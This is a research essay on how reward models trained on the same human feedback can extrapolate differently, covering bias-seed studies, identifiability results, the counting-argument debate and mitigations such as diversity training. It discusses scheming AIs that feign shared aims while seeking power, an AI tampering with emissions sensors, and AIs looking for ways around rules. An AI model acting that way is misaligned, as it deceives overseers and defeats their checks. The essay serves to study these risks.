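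### Dispositions that come from the base model

Some evidence suggests that models fine-tuned from the same base model keep fairly similar dispositions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* examines 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, where a model's choice depends on whether a treatment is described as having "90% survival" or "10% mortality". The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions with example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three seeds for each combination. A bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic bias and a negative score means the reverse of the usual human bias.

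Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base and 1.33 between models with different bases. It was 1.24 between models with the same fine-tuning data and 1.28 between models with different fine-tuning data. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.104 when the researchers grouped models by base and 0.028 when they grouped them by fine-tuning data, so even the groups with the same base overlapped heavily. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned.

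The scores of individual runs are much less steady, as these examples show.

| Base model and data | Bias | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Preference for the status quo | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Extra weight on negative information | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Framing effect | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| T5, Flan | Overvaluing what one owns | 0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
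| T5, Flan | Favouring one's own group | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |
| T5, Flan | Judging valid arguments by believability | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The three OLMo models in the table scored 45% to 46% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the three T5 models all scored 51%. Yet one OLMo model leaned towards keeping things as they are while the other two leaned towards change.

The researchers describe the variation between seeds as moderate, and it is small for many of the biases, but many of the biases are themselves close to zero. For OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2, the standard deviation between seeds averages 0.10 across the 32 biases, while the mean scores average 0.11 in magnitude. Averaging over seeds recovers a pattern, since the averages correlated with the scores of the versions that the models' own developers had fine-tuned (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). But a developer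 who trains and releases one model gets the result of only one seed, which may have a particular bias in the opposite direction from the average.

The difference in "pretraining" between OLMo and T5 also includes size, architecture and training text, so the results can't show whether two copies of OLMo pretrained from different seeds would have similar biases. In the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained, changing only the pretraining seed lowered agreement.

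## Does the same feedback leave more than one extrapolation of human values?

The experiments so far used sentences, photographs, reward scores and small mazes. An argument from them to human values needs several more premises:

1. Models that fit the same data equally well can extrapolate differently.
2. Developers build learned models of human values with pipelines of this kind, by training on human feedback.
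3. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would create options unlike any on which people gave feedback.
4. The rival extrapolations would rank those options differently enough to matter.

If all four hold, human feedback alone doesn't determine what a superintelligence would pursue. The rest depends on the inductive bias and the seed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a strong version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and on its website. The web page *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI may have acquired a preference for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, or a mixture of many such preferences. Any of these could lead it to paint this barn red, but they would lead to different behaviour if it became much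 smarter. Another page, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, makes the same point about chatbots. In ordinary cases, a chatbot would help whether it wanted to help or had stranger drives that happened to produce helpful behaviour.

The argument combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that different extrapolations can fit the same feedback, which is nearly a mathematical fact. The second is that training produces these extrapolations, and how often it does is an empirical question about each pipeline. The third is that they cause harm, which depends on what people value and what the AI can do.

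### Wellbeing and approval

Suppose raters compare an assistant's replies, and only two features matter: the user's wellbeing after the reply (w) and the user's approval of it (a). In every training pair, the difference in w equals the difference in a. For example, one reply has w = 3 and a = 4, and the other w = 1 and a = 2.

One reward model scores replies by wellbeing and another by approval. The two replies' scores differ by 2 under both models, so by the Bradley–Terry formula both predict that raters will choose the first reply 88% of the time. They make identical predictions for every other pair too, and so does any mixture

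r_c = c·w + (1 − c)·a.

No held-out test on pairs of this kind can distinguish one value of c from another.

Now suppose an AI system could introduce an entertainment service that people love but that leaves them lonelier. Compared with changing nothing (w = 0, a = 0), the service has w = −2 and a = +5. Its score is −2c + 5(1 − c), or 5 − 7c.

| Weight on wellbeing, c | Score of the new service | Predicted share who prefer it to no change |
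|---|---|---|
| 1 (wellbeing only) | −2 | 12% |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 0 (approval only) | 5 | 99% |

A reward model rejects the service if c is above 5/7 and accepts it if c is below. The feedback doesn't determine c, so its value depends on the training pipeline. If training picks the smallest parameters that fit the feedback and the model represents both features on the same scale, c is 0.5 and the model accepts the service. If an earlier layer doubles the wellbeing feature, c is 0.8 and the model rejects the service.

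Real feedback would include some pairs in which wellbeing and approval don't change together, and those would favour some values of c over others. But real options also have more than two features. If a reward is a weighted sum of k features, and the feature differences within training pairs vary in only m independent directions, the pairs leave k − m directions in the space of weights unconstrained. In the two-feature example, k is 2 and m is 1, and adding a million more pairs of the same kind would not change m.

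### What comparisons can determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which ambiguities remain when the supply of feedback is unlimited. Let R* be the true reward function and f(R) the data that a reward function R would produce. A good learner may return any R′ with f(R′) = f(R*). Let g(R) be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

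f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*).

In their setting, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and each transition from a state s to a state s′ has a reward. If raters compare stretches of behaviour of any length and make mistakes at the rates the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the data determine the reward of every possible transition. They also determine the constant that comparisons between replies to one prompt leave undetermined, because raters can compare a single step with no step at all.

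If raters compare only complete histories, the reward can also change by what theorists call potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here a is the action, Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. When we add up the discounted rewards along a history, each Φ term cancels with the next, leaving only the one for the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

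Raters who never make mistakes provide less information than noisy raters. Their choices reveal only the order of the options, while a noisy rater's error rate also reveals how far apart two options are. Suppose a perfect rater prefers A to B and B to C. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 fit these choices, as do 10, 2 and 0. Under the first scores, B is worth more than an even gamble between A and C (2 versus an average of 1.5), but under the second, the gamble is worth more (5 versus 2).

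For most other kinds of feedback, Skalse and colleagues find that the remaining ambiguity does no harm if the developer wants the best policy for the same environment. This is not guaranteed in a new environment. Suppose an AI learns from demonstrations, and an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. The demonstrator's behaviour depends only on the action's average reward, say 1. Rewards of 1 and 1 for A and B fit the demonstrations, as do 10 and −8, or −8 and 10. If A happens 90% of the time in the new environment, the action's average reward is 1, 8.2 or −6.2, depending on which pair the AI learned. The researchers prove that, wherever the probabilities have changed, we can choose any average reward for each action and some reward function that fits the demonstrations will produce it. The proof requires that rewards can depend on the outcome as well as the action.

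Comparisons avoid this problem because raters can judge A and B separately. But they don't determine the reward of anything that could not happen in training. Skalse and colleagues note that when very different states are reachable in the new environment, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias. Premise 3 describes such a case.

These theorems assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose, and the researchers doubt that real people fit such models perfectly. The theorems also treat the reward of each transition as a separate number, so feedback on one transition doesn't constrain the reward of another. But neural reward models generalize from feedback on one case to similar cases. The theorems therefore establish what the data alone can determine, and a trained model will usually get more than that right.

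### If people's choices may be irrational

Skalse and colleagues assume that the learner knows how people turn their preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. Someone who always takes tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, like coffee and always choose the worse option, or have no preference and act from habit. Watching more of their choices can't show which explanation is right.

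"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a pair (p, R), where the planner p is a function that turns a reward function R into a policy. The pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function is part of a pair compatible with π, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

Learning theorists usually escape such results by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Since applying p to R yields π, a compatible pair can't be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

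- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

A sensible account of a person's values and biases would be longer than any of these. It also has a mirror image, in which the person has exactly the opposite values but behaves as if they held the original ones. The two accounts are about the same length, so a preference for simplicity can't be used to choose between them.

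These claims are partly informal, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and some contrived languages would reverse the ranking. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or planning that it can't get from observation. People often agree on when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests they share such assumptions.

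Developers of reward models who use the Bradley–Terry formula already assume that raters tend to choose the better output and err at random. If raters consistently prefer flattering outputs to better ones, this assumption is false, and collecting more comparisons will only make the reward model score flattery highly more reliably. That would be a structural failure, since every model that predicts the raters well would share it.

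Both papers support the claim that rival extrapolations exist. Neither estimates how often training finds one.

### What repeated training can prove

Retraining reward models with new seeds provides some evidence of how often the same feedback leaves more than one extrapolation. If two equally accurate reward models rank a new option differently, accuracy did not determine how the models extrapolate. But we can't tell from the disagreement which model is right, and both may be wrong.

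Agreement between runs proves less than disagreement, because the training pipeline may favor one of several solutions that fit the feedback equally well. In the example above, a pipeline that always picks the smallest parameters would return c = 0.5 on every run, so models trained with a hundred different seeds would all accept the service that makes people lonelier.

Agreement is also weak evidence when good runs are rare. Of the 278 models that Yang and Park pretrained on city distances, 15 (5.4%) reached an out-of-distribution accuracy of 0.30 after fine-tuning. If each new run has a 5.4% chance of reaching that accuracy, the probability that ten runs all miss it is 0.946¹⁰, or 57%. A developer would need 54 runs for a 95% chance that at least one reaches it.

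The developer would then have to recognise it. Runs that never generalised fitted the fine-tuning task as well as runs that did, so Yang and Park could identify the good ones only because they knew where the cities were. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for unfamiliar moral choices. The 5.4% comes from an artificial task, so it isn't an estimate of how often reward models extrapolate well, but it does show how easily a small ensemble could contain no good model.

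### Lack of skill or different values?

The syntax results support premise 1, but they are poor evidence that capable systems would end up with different aims. When a BERT model misreads "The doctor was paid by the actor", that is a mistake rather than a different view about grammar, and more capable models make fewer such mistakes. The same is true of the models that placed cities badly and the networks that missed eye disease.

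The maze agents are better evidence for different aims, since most of them quickly reached an object but differed in which one they pursued. The CoinRun agents were also skilful at the wrong task. This evidence therefore comes from much simpler systems than the ones that worry people.

The distinction matters less for reward models. A reward model that can't distinguish wellbeing from approval lacks a skill, but a policy trained against it may become very good at winning approval. A capable AI might also understand the difference and still not act on it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between an AI knowing which options fit its instructions and choosing those options. A more capable AI would know which options fit, but whether it chooses them depends on how its motivations generalise.

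### Does human text narrow the options?

Language models read a vast amount of human writing before they receive any feedback. Carlsmith argues that they therefore learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, which makes training more likely to build their motivations from those concepts. He also thinks that developers have produced good behaviour fairly easily with basic methods, and that this behaviour has carried over reasonably well to somewhat unfamiliar inputs. He says that people who count strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the good behaviour as evidence that it is easier.

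Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to reproduce, yet when sperm banks made it possible for some people to have hundreds of offspring, few rushed to use them. In an informal online poll, they also asked more than 1,500 respondents whether they would pay $1 for a million children to each carry one of their chromosomes. Since people have 46 chromosomes, this is genetically equivalent to having about 21,700 children, but 49% declined. They warn readers not to take the poll too seriously.

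Carlsmith replies that evolution could not have aimed human motivation at genetic fitness because humans had no concept of it until recently, whereas language models learn the relevant concepts early. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues more generally that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. But the narrower claim that equally good models extrapolate differently is testable, because researchers can retrain a pipeline and compare the results.

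Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human text makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...* they say this "doesn't help much". They compare training on human text to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting their typos, which improves the odds enormously but leaves them hopeless. The analogy illustrates their conclusion but provides no evidence about the odds for AIs.

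The experiments on reward models suggest that pretraining rules out many bizarre extrapolations but leaves a choice between familiar ones. Llama-based models favoured "Freedom" and Gemma-based models favoured "Love", and both are human values. Wellbeing and approval are ordinary human concepts too, so the worked example doesn't depend on an AI having alien concepts.

### Counting possible models

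Some people further argue that training will probably find a harmful extrapolation, because harmful ones vastly outnumber good ones. Belrose and Pope (2024) attack this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly target a report by Carlsmith on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share people's aims while planning to gain power. The report includes the argument that a wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme, while a well-behaved AI needs fairly specific ones, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

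They construct a parallel argument with a false conclusion. Suppose a network learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions get every training example right. Nearly all of them give wrong answers to almost all the other problems. We would predict from this count that the network can't learn to add, but real networks do generalise to new problems.

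Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which ordinary training avoided many bad solutions that it could have reached. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but fail on other data. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. They lay near the solution that ordinary training found in parameter space, which scored 98.5%.

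According to Belrose and Pope, the counting argument misuses the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside depends on how we pick the chord. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, the proportion of possible goals that are friendly depends on how we list the goals.

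In the notation used earlier for training on a dataset S, the quantity we need is

P(bad extrapolation) = Σ P(f | S), summed over the functions f in F* that extrapolate badly.

The total probability of the bad functions depends on how probable each one is, not just on how many there are. A million bad functions, each with a probability of one in ten billion, would have a total probability of only one in ten thousand.

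In the discussion below the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objects that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. Other participants explain that we should count parameter settings or programs, not functions. Far more settings compute a simple function than a complicated one, so functions that generalise can make up most of such a count. The addition example then no longer discredits counting. Hubinger adds that he has no airtight proof that training would produce deceptive AI.

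This reply turns the dispute into one about simplicity, but the simplest rule that fits the feedback may not be the one people want. Approval is often visible in a user's next message, while wellbeing may take months to show, so approval could well be the easier rule to learn.

The addition example is also limited because it concerns new problems from the same source as the training data, and every model in F* does well on those by definition. Networks' success at ordinary generalisation therefore can't show that they will extrapolate as people want. Belrose and Pope also cite Miller and colleagues as evidence that good performance carries over to quite different test sets. One reader pointed out that Miller and colleagues compared ordinary test accuracy with accuracy on shifted data, not training accuracy with test accuracy. Even a close relation between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy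 on shifted data can hide differences between equally accurate models.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AIs will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument that scheming is likely doesn't show that it is this unlikely, so their figure depends on their other claims. For example, they argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues. They also deny that an AI has a goal beyond its patterns of behaviour. Even if they are right about this, the problem of value extrapolation remains, because it concerns the judgments a model gives, whatever produces them.

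*Counting arguments in AI safety* accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the counting is from how training works. A commenter answers that friendly goals will occupy a tiny share of almost any space of goals unless someone builds in very specific information. The author replies that few of the possible sets of DNA for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. Training on human feedback also supplies specific information, but nobody knows in advance how much.

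Repeated training runs give better evidence of how often models trained the same way extrapolate differently, and the frequency varies between pipelines. The maze agents often learned different goals in different runs, while nearly all the CoinRun agents learned the same unintended one. Reward models with different pretraining seeds selected different outputs more than half the time but largely agreed on what counted as an improvement.

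### How unfamiliar would the options be?

Feedback mostly covers things people can already do or imagine. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI's good behaviour depends on a balance between its internal drives, its intelligence and its surroundings. A smarter AI that could reshape its surroundings would upset this balance. Optimising for high reward also pushes a system towards unfamiliar options. For example, policies trained against reward models wrote summaries twice as long as before.

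Carlsmith thinks developers can avoid this by restricting what an AI is able to do, so that its motivations need to work only in the situations it actually faces. He focuses mainly on systems of intermediate capability that could help with safety research before anyone builds a superintelligence. Premise 3 is therefore much more plausible for an unrestricted superintelligence than for a closely restricted assistant.

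Unfamiliar options don't guarantee failure either. Carlsmith points out that image classifiers recognise cats in new kinds of pictures even though they process images differently from people. He suspects choosing options that fit an instruction may be a similar problem, if the training data are accurate and the AI isn't deliberately hiding how it would behave.

### People extrapolate differently too

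Human values may not have a single correct extrapolation. Someone who believes that a good life consists of happiness would reject the entertainment service, while someone who believes that it consists of getting what one wants might accept it. Both would make the same choices on the training pairs, because wellbeing and approval always went together there. Unanimous feedback can therefore hide a moral disagreement between raters.

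According to a participant in a discussion linked to *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, the central premise of one of Carlsmith's essays is that people might have non-overlapping utility functions even after careful reflection. If they do, R* doesn't exist. There is instead a family of human extrapolations, and an AI that departs from one may be following another.

This changes what counts as an error, but an AI's extrapolation could still fall outside the whole family. Most people would also reject some members of the family. Another participant in that discussion would be horrified if a personality now found in about 1% of people spread to 90%. People can also settle moral disagreements through argument, voting and compromise, but an underspecified pipeline bypasses these and leaves the decision partly to a random seed.

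### How close is close enough?

Two extrapolations can differ and both be good enough. Suppose that, across the new options, the learned reward and the true value each follow a standard bell curve, and their correlation is ρ. An AI looks at 1,000 options and picks the one with the highest learned reward. If the learned reward were perfect, the chosen option would have an average true value of 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Otherwise the average is ρ × 3.2:

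| Correlation ρ | Average true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −1.6 |

Two reward models with a correlation of 0.7 may choose different options, but both choices are much better than a random one. With a negative correlation, the AI does harm, and searching through more options makes the harm worse. Results from reward models are fairly encouraging, since about 76% of the gain in summary quality remained when measured with models that had different pretraining seeds. But this figure only measures agreement between models, which may share errors. The calculation also assumes that the correlation holds for the most extreme options. That assumption failed for small reward models, where assistant replies got worse as policies optimised the reward more strongly.

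In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict an extreme case, in which an advanced AI steers towards something that seems pointless and alien to people and causes human extinction as a side effect. They think an AI has to care in exactly the right way to avoid this, and that training would almost never produce such an AI.

Carlsmith accepts much of this for an AI that optimises the long-term future as hard as it can. He agrees that slightly wrong values could then produce a world that is nearly worthless to people, and that current methods can't get an AI's values exactly right. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, an aim he expects to tolerate more error.

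He compares an AI that values honesty with one that values "schmonesty", an invented concept that matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs from it in some other cases. Both AIs belong to the near-optimal set. The second is dangerous only if it encounters a situation where the two concepts differ and the difference leads to something catastrophic rather than merely odd. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares show that motivations won't generalise perfectly but do too little to show that the imperfections would be catastrophic.

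Carlsmith also acknowledges that strange motivations are harder to predict, and that an AI able to destroy the world must be far more reliable than an image classifier. One of his main worries is that an AI pursuing a long-term goal will look for ways around its rules. If it has many routes to power, a rule against lying may only lead it to choose one without lies. An AI that followed schmonesty instead would have still more routes, because it could also tell any lie that schmonesty permits.

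## What can narrow the set of extrapolations?

Every model in the near-optimal set F* does about equally well on in-distribution data, so a developer who wants a particular one has to add a criterion for choosing it. This is the main practical conclusion of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. D'Amour and colleagues add that the new criterion need not reduce in-distribution accuracy, because the models it excludes do no better on that data than the ones it keeps.

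A popular alternative is to average the predictions of many models. On familiar data this usually raises accuracy, because all the models are mostly right and their errors partly cancel. On unfamiliar data some models may be much worse than others, and the average includes them. When D'Amour and colleagues averaged their 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers, the average never beat the best single model on pixelated photographs, though a developer could have identified that model only by testing on such photographs.

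### Selecting models with stress tests

The simplest criterion is a model's score on a stress test. A developer trains many models, tests each one and keeps the best. The scores of the 50 ResNet-50 models on pixelated photographs had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best model should score about 5 points above the average.

A model that does well on one test may do badly on another. The best of 100 models on one test typically scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If scores on that test and a second test have a correlation of 0.2, about the highest between HANS and the other BERT stress tests, the same model would score only about 0.5 standard deviations above average on the second. If one run in ten passes any given test, only one in 100,000 passes five unrelated tests. D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers design tests for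 each application's requirements instead of standardising on particular benchmarks.

Selection can't help when every run has the same fault. For example, none of McCoy's 100 BERT runs handled passive sentences well. Most stress tests also require correct answers, which nobody has for options that people can't evaluate. Contrastive tests are a partial exception, because a tester who doesn't know the right judgment can still check that the model's judgment stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. But a model can pass such a test by giving the same wrong judgment both times.

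### Training models to differ

New random seeds produce candidates with the same inductive bias, so researchers have looked for other members of F* by training several models together and penalising similarity between them.

Teney and colleagues, in *Predicting is not Understanding*, tested this on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a car or truck. In the training collages, any one of the four pictures was enough to determine the label. Models trained in the ordinary way used only the digit. They scored 99.8% on new collages where the digit still matched the label, and about 50%, which is chance, on collages where only one of the other pictures did.

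The researchers then trained a group of models to minimise

average prediction loss + λ₁ × average of cos²(∇fᵢ(x), ∇fⱼ(x)) + λ₂ × average of ‖P(∇fᵢ(x)) − ∇fᵢ(x)‖².

The gradient ∇fᵢ(x) measures how sensitive model i's output is to each pixel of image x. The second term is large when two models respond to the same changes, and zero when their gradients are perpendicular. With only the first two terms, each model can avoid the second term's penalty by relying on a few pixels that the other models don't use. The third term discourages this. P projects a gradient onto the directions in which real images vary, so the term penalises models for responding to changes that real images rarely show.

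The table gives the average accuracy over four tests, in each of which only one of the four pictures matches the label.

| Training method | Models trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8 | 62.5% |
| Penalty for similar gradients | 8 | 63.0% |
| Penalty for similar gradients | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Both penalties | 8 | 76.2% |
| Both penalties, then fine-tuning without them | 8 | 84.8% |
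| Ordinary training on data from each test's own source | 8 | 85.5% |

Combining selected models into one raised the average to 85.4%, about the same as training on the right data. On Camelyon17, the dataset of tissue images from different hospitals, the method raised accuracy at the new hospital from 68.4% to 82.5%. The researchers kept an existing network fixed and retrained only its final classifier, so the network already contained useful information that its original classifier had not used.

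These accuracies are for the best model on each test, which the researchers picked using the test results. In practice a developer would need another way to choose. The models that did best at one unfamiliar hospital were typically not the ones that did best at another. But labeling a small sample from the new hospital would have been enough, because accuracy on 1% of its images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the full test.

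Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a method that includes the choice. They train one network with several output layers, called heads, to minimise

Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

L is the ordinary loss on labelled training data. The other two terms use unlabelled examples of the new kind of input. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which is zero when one head's answer is no help in predicting the other's. The method penalizes mutual information instead of rewarding disagreement because two heads that always gave opposite answers would disagree completely while using the same feature. The last term keeps each head's mix of labels close to an expected mix p(y), so that a head can't become independent by giving every new input the same label.

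Teney and colleagues object that a method with two heads could not find all four features in their collages. Lee and colleagues used two heads in most experiments, but on a toy problem they trained 20, which together covered the range of straight-line boundaries that fitted the data.

Diversity training can find rules that every ordinary run misses, as the collages show. It helps little with structural failures, because the prediction loss then penalizes the right rule. Both methods also need examples of the unfamiliar inputs. Developers can collect these without evaluating them, but they could only guess at the options a superintelligence might create.

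### Asking people where the candidates disagree

Lee and colleagues illustrate the second stage of their method with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One head might learn to recognise the animal and the other the background. A person who labels a single photograph of a cow in the desert can settle which head is right. To find such cases, the program ranks the unlabelled inputs by

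Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|, summed over pairs of heads,

and a person labels the few with the highest totals. The developer keeps the head that agrees with the most labels.

One test of the method used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In the training set, every waterbird was in front of water and every landbird in front of land. Training two heads to differ, then using 16 labels to choose between them, gave 82.4% accuracy on the combination of bird and background that was handled worst. Two independently trained models reached 36.0% on the same measure with the same selection step, barely above their 34.8% as a plain ensemble. Asking people for labels therefore helped very little when both candidates relied on the background.

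Training heads to differ gave better results with four labels than two other methods achieved with 128. On Camelyon17, this method reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. It did worse on a collection of celebrity faces, where its accuracy on the group it handled worst was 55.0%. Another method reached 81.1% when researchers used group labels to tune the settings, but 40.6% when they tuned by average accuracy. The two-headed method scored 55.0% either way.

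A program that selects cases for labeling only where the candidate models disagree will miss an error they all share, such as scoring answers too highly because they contain lists. Labeling randomly chosen cases could reveal the error, but it uses more labels on cases where the candidates agree and are right.

People also have to be able to answer the program's questions correctly. The wellbeing and approval models from the earlier example disagree about the entertainment service, so the program would ask about it, but raters who have only seen how much users enjoy the service may answer wrongly. Lee and colleagues suggest another approach that needs no labels for unfamiliar cases. They trained two heads on images that paired a digit with a car or truck, then used a technique that highlights the part of an image a prediction depends on. On one training image, both heads predicted the same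 label, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A person who knows that the label refers to the vehicle can choose the second head.

This could in principle extend to options people can't evaluate, because the person judges the reason for a decision in a familiar case. But it is much easier to check that a model's decision depends on the truck in an image than that a reward model's score depends on wellbeing.

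### Concept extrapolation

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to human concepts, using death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always went together. A police AI trained on that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. The researchers use "model splintering" to mean a change in the world that separates features a concept had joined. An AI can also cause the separation itself. For example, an AI whose task is to reduce carbon dioxide emissions could tamper with the sensors that measure the gas.

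Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Franklin and colleagues call this "value extrapolation" when the concept is a value or goal, so their use of the term implies that the extrapolation succeeds. Their paper is conceptual and reports no tests.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in the CoinRun experiment, where a person's choice between two candidate rewards led the agent to collect the coin more often. The program found the candidates using only the training data and images from the first 50 time steps of 50 new levels. The person then saw one high-scoring image for each candidate, and their single choice guided all further training. Unlike the standard agent, the retrained agent also turned back for coins it had passed.

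The experiment covers one game, and the program is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it would do elsewhere. The program had to separate two rewards whose difference is visible on the screen. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the approach could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation, but one game with two candidate rewards is weak evidence for that.

Still, a person can choose between rules without evaluating every option the rules will apply to. A doctor in 1890 who knew nothing about transplants could have said whether a stopped heart mattered in itself or only because the patient would never wake up, and that answer would have applied correctly to transplant surgery. It might not apply to a future technology that can rebuild a damaged brain, so someone would have to ask again. The approach also fails if the right rule is missing from the list. If the program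 had proposed only reaching the right-hand end and reaching the nearest wall, neither choice would have led the agent to the coin.

### Acting cautiously where candidates disagree

Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" agent, which maximised the average of the two candidate rewards without a person choosing between them. It collected the coin in 65.42% of levels, about halfway between the standard agent and the one guided by a person's choice. Averaging the rewards worked fairly well because an agent can usually get the coin and then continue to the right.

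Averaging works less well when the candidates conflict. In the earlier example, an equal mixture of the wellbeing and approval models accepted the entertainment service. An agent that maximises the lower of the two scores would reject it, because the service scores −2 under the wellbeing model, while making no change scores 0 under both.

Banerjee and colleagues build caution into training through their penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is heavier where reward models disagree. If R̂ is the average score from several reward models, σ² is the variance of their scores and π₀ is the starting policy, the trained policy π maximises the average of

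R̂(x, y) − σ²(x, y) × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

In a simulation with three possible answers, the worst answer had the least reliable score. A policy that ignored this unreliability had a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy, compared with 0.15% for a policy that allowed for it. The cautious policy may perform worse than the other one when the scores are accurate.

Caution can be applied to options nobody can evaluate, since it requires only that the candidates disagree. But it does not protect against errors they share. If all the reward models overrate an answer by the same amount, σ² is close to zero, so the penalty almost vanishes and the policy can move towards that answer.

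A more diverse set of candidates is more likely to include one that rejects a bad option, but also more likely to include one that rejects a good option. Suppose an agent acts only if all 20 candidates accept an option, and each candidate wrongly rejects 10% of good options independently of the others. The agent would accept only about 12% of good options. A developer who wants a useful agent has to weight or discard some candidates, which requires one of the other criteria.

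### Changing what the training data determine

Developers can also change training so that fewer extrapolations fit. One way is to use domain knowledge to constrain the model, as D'Amour and colleagues did when they removed the time stamps from the kidney-injury records. The condition was about equally common at all hours, appearing in 2.2% to 2.4% of records. Among records with a creatinine test, however, the rate was 5% to 6% before noon and about 9% later, so the time of day helped predict the condition mainly because of when doctors ordered tests. D'Amour and colleagues also cite Webster and colleagues, who reduced gendered correlations in BERT-based models with little or no loss of accuracy.

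A constraint can correct an error that every training run shares, and it applies to new inputs without anyone evaluating them. But a network may recover the forbidden information from other features. For example, a network constrained to ignore the time of day might still infer it from the number of laboratory values in a record, which varied with the time. Whoever sets the constraint also has to know which feature shouldn't matter. Constraining a reward model to ignore approval would be unwise, since people's approval is often good evidence about their wellbeing.

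A developer can instead collect feedback that separates the features. Suppose two replies lead to equal approval, but one leaves the user's wellbeing a point higher. A reward model with weight c on wellbeing scores that reply higher by c, so it predicts that 73% of raters will prefer it if c is 1, 62% if c is 0.5, and 50% if c is 0. A few hundred such comparisons could distinguish these values, whereas a million of the original kind could not. This works only if raters can tell how the replies affect wellbeing.

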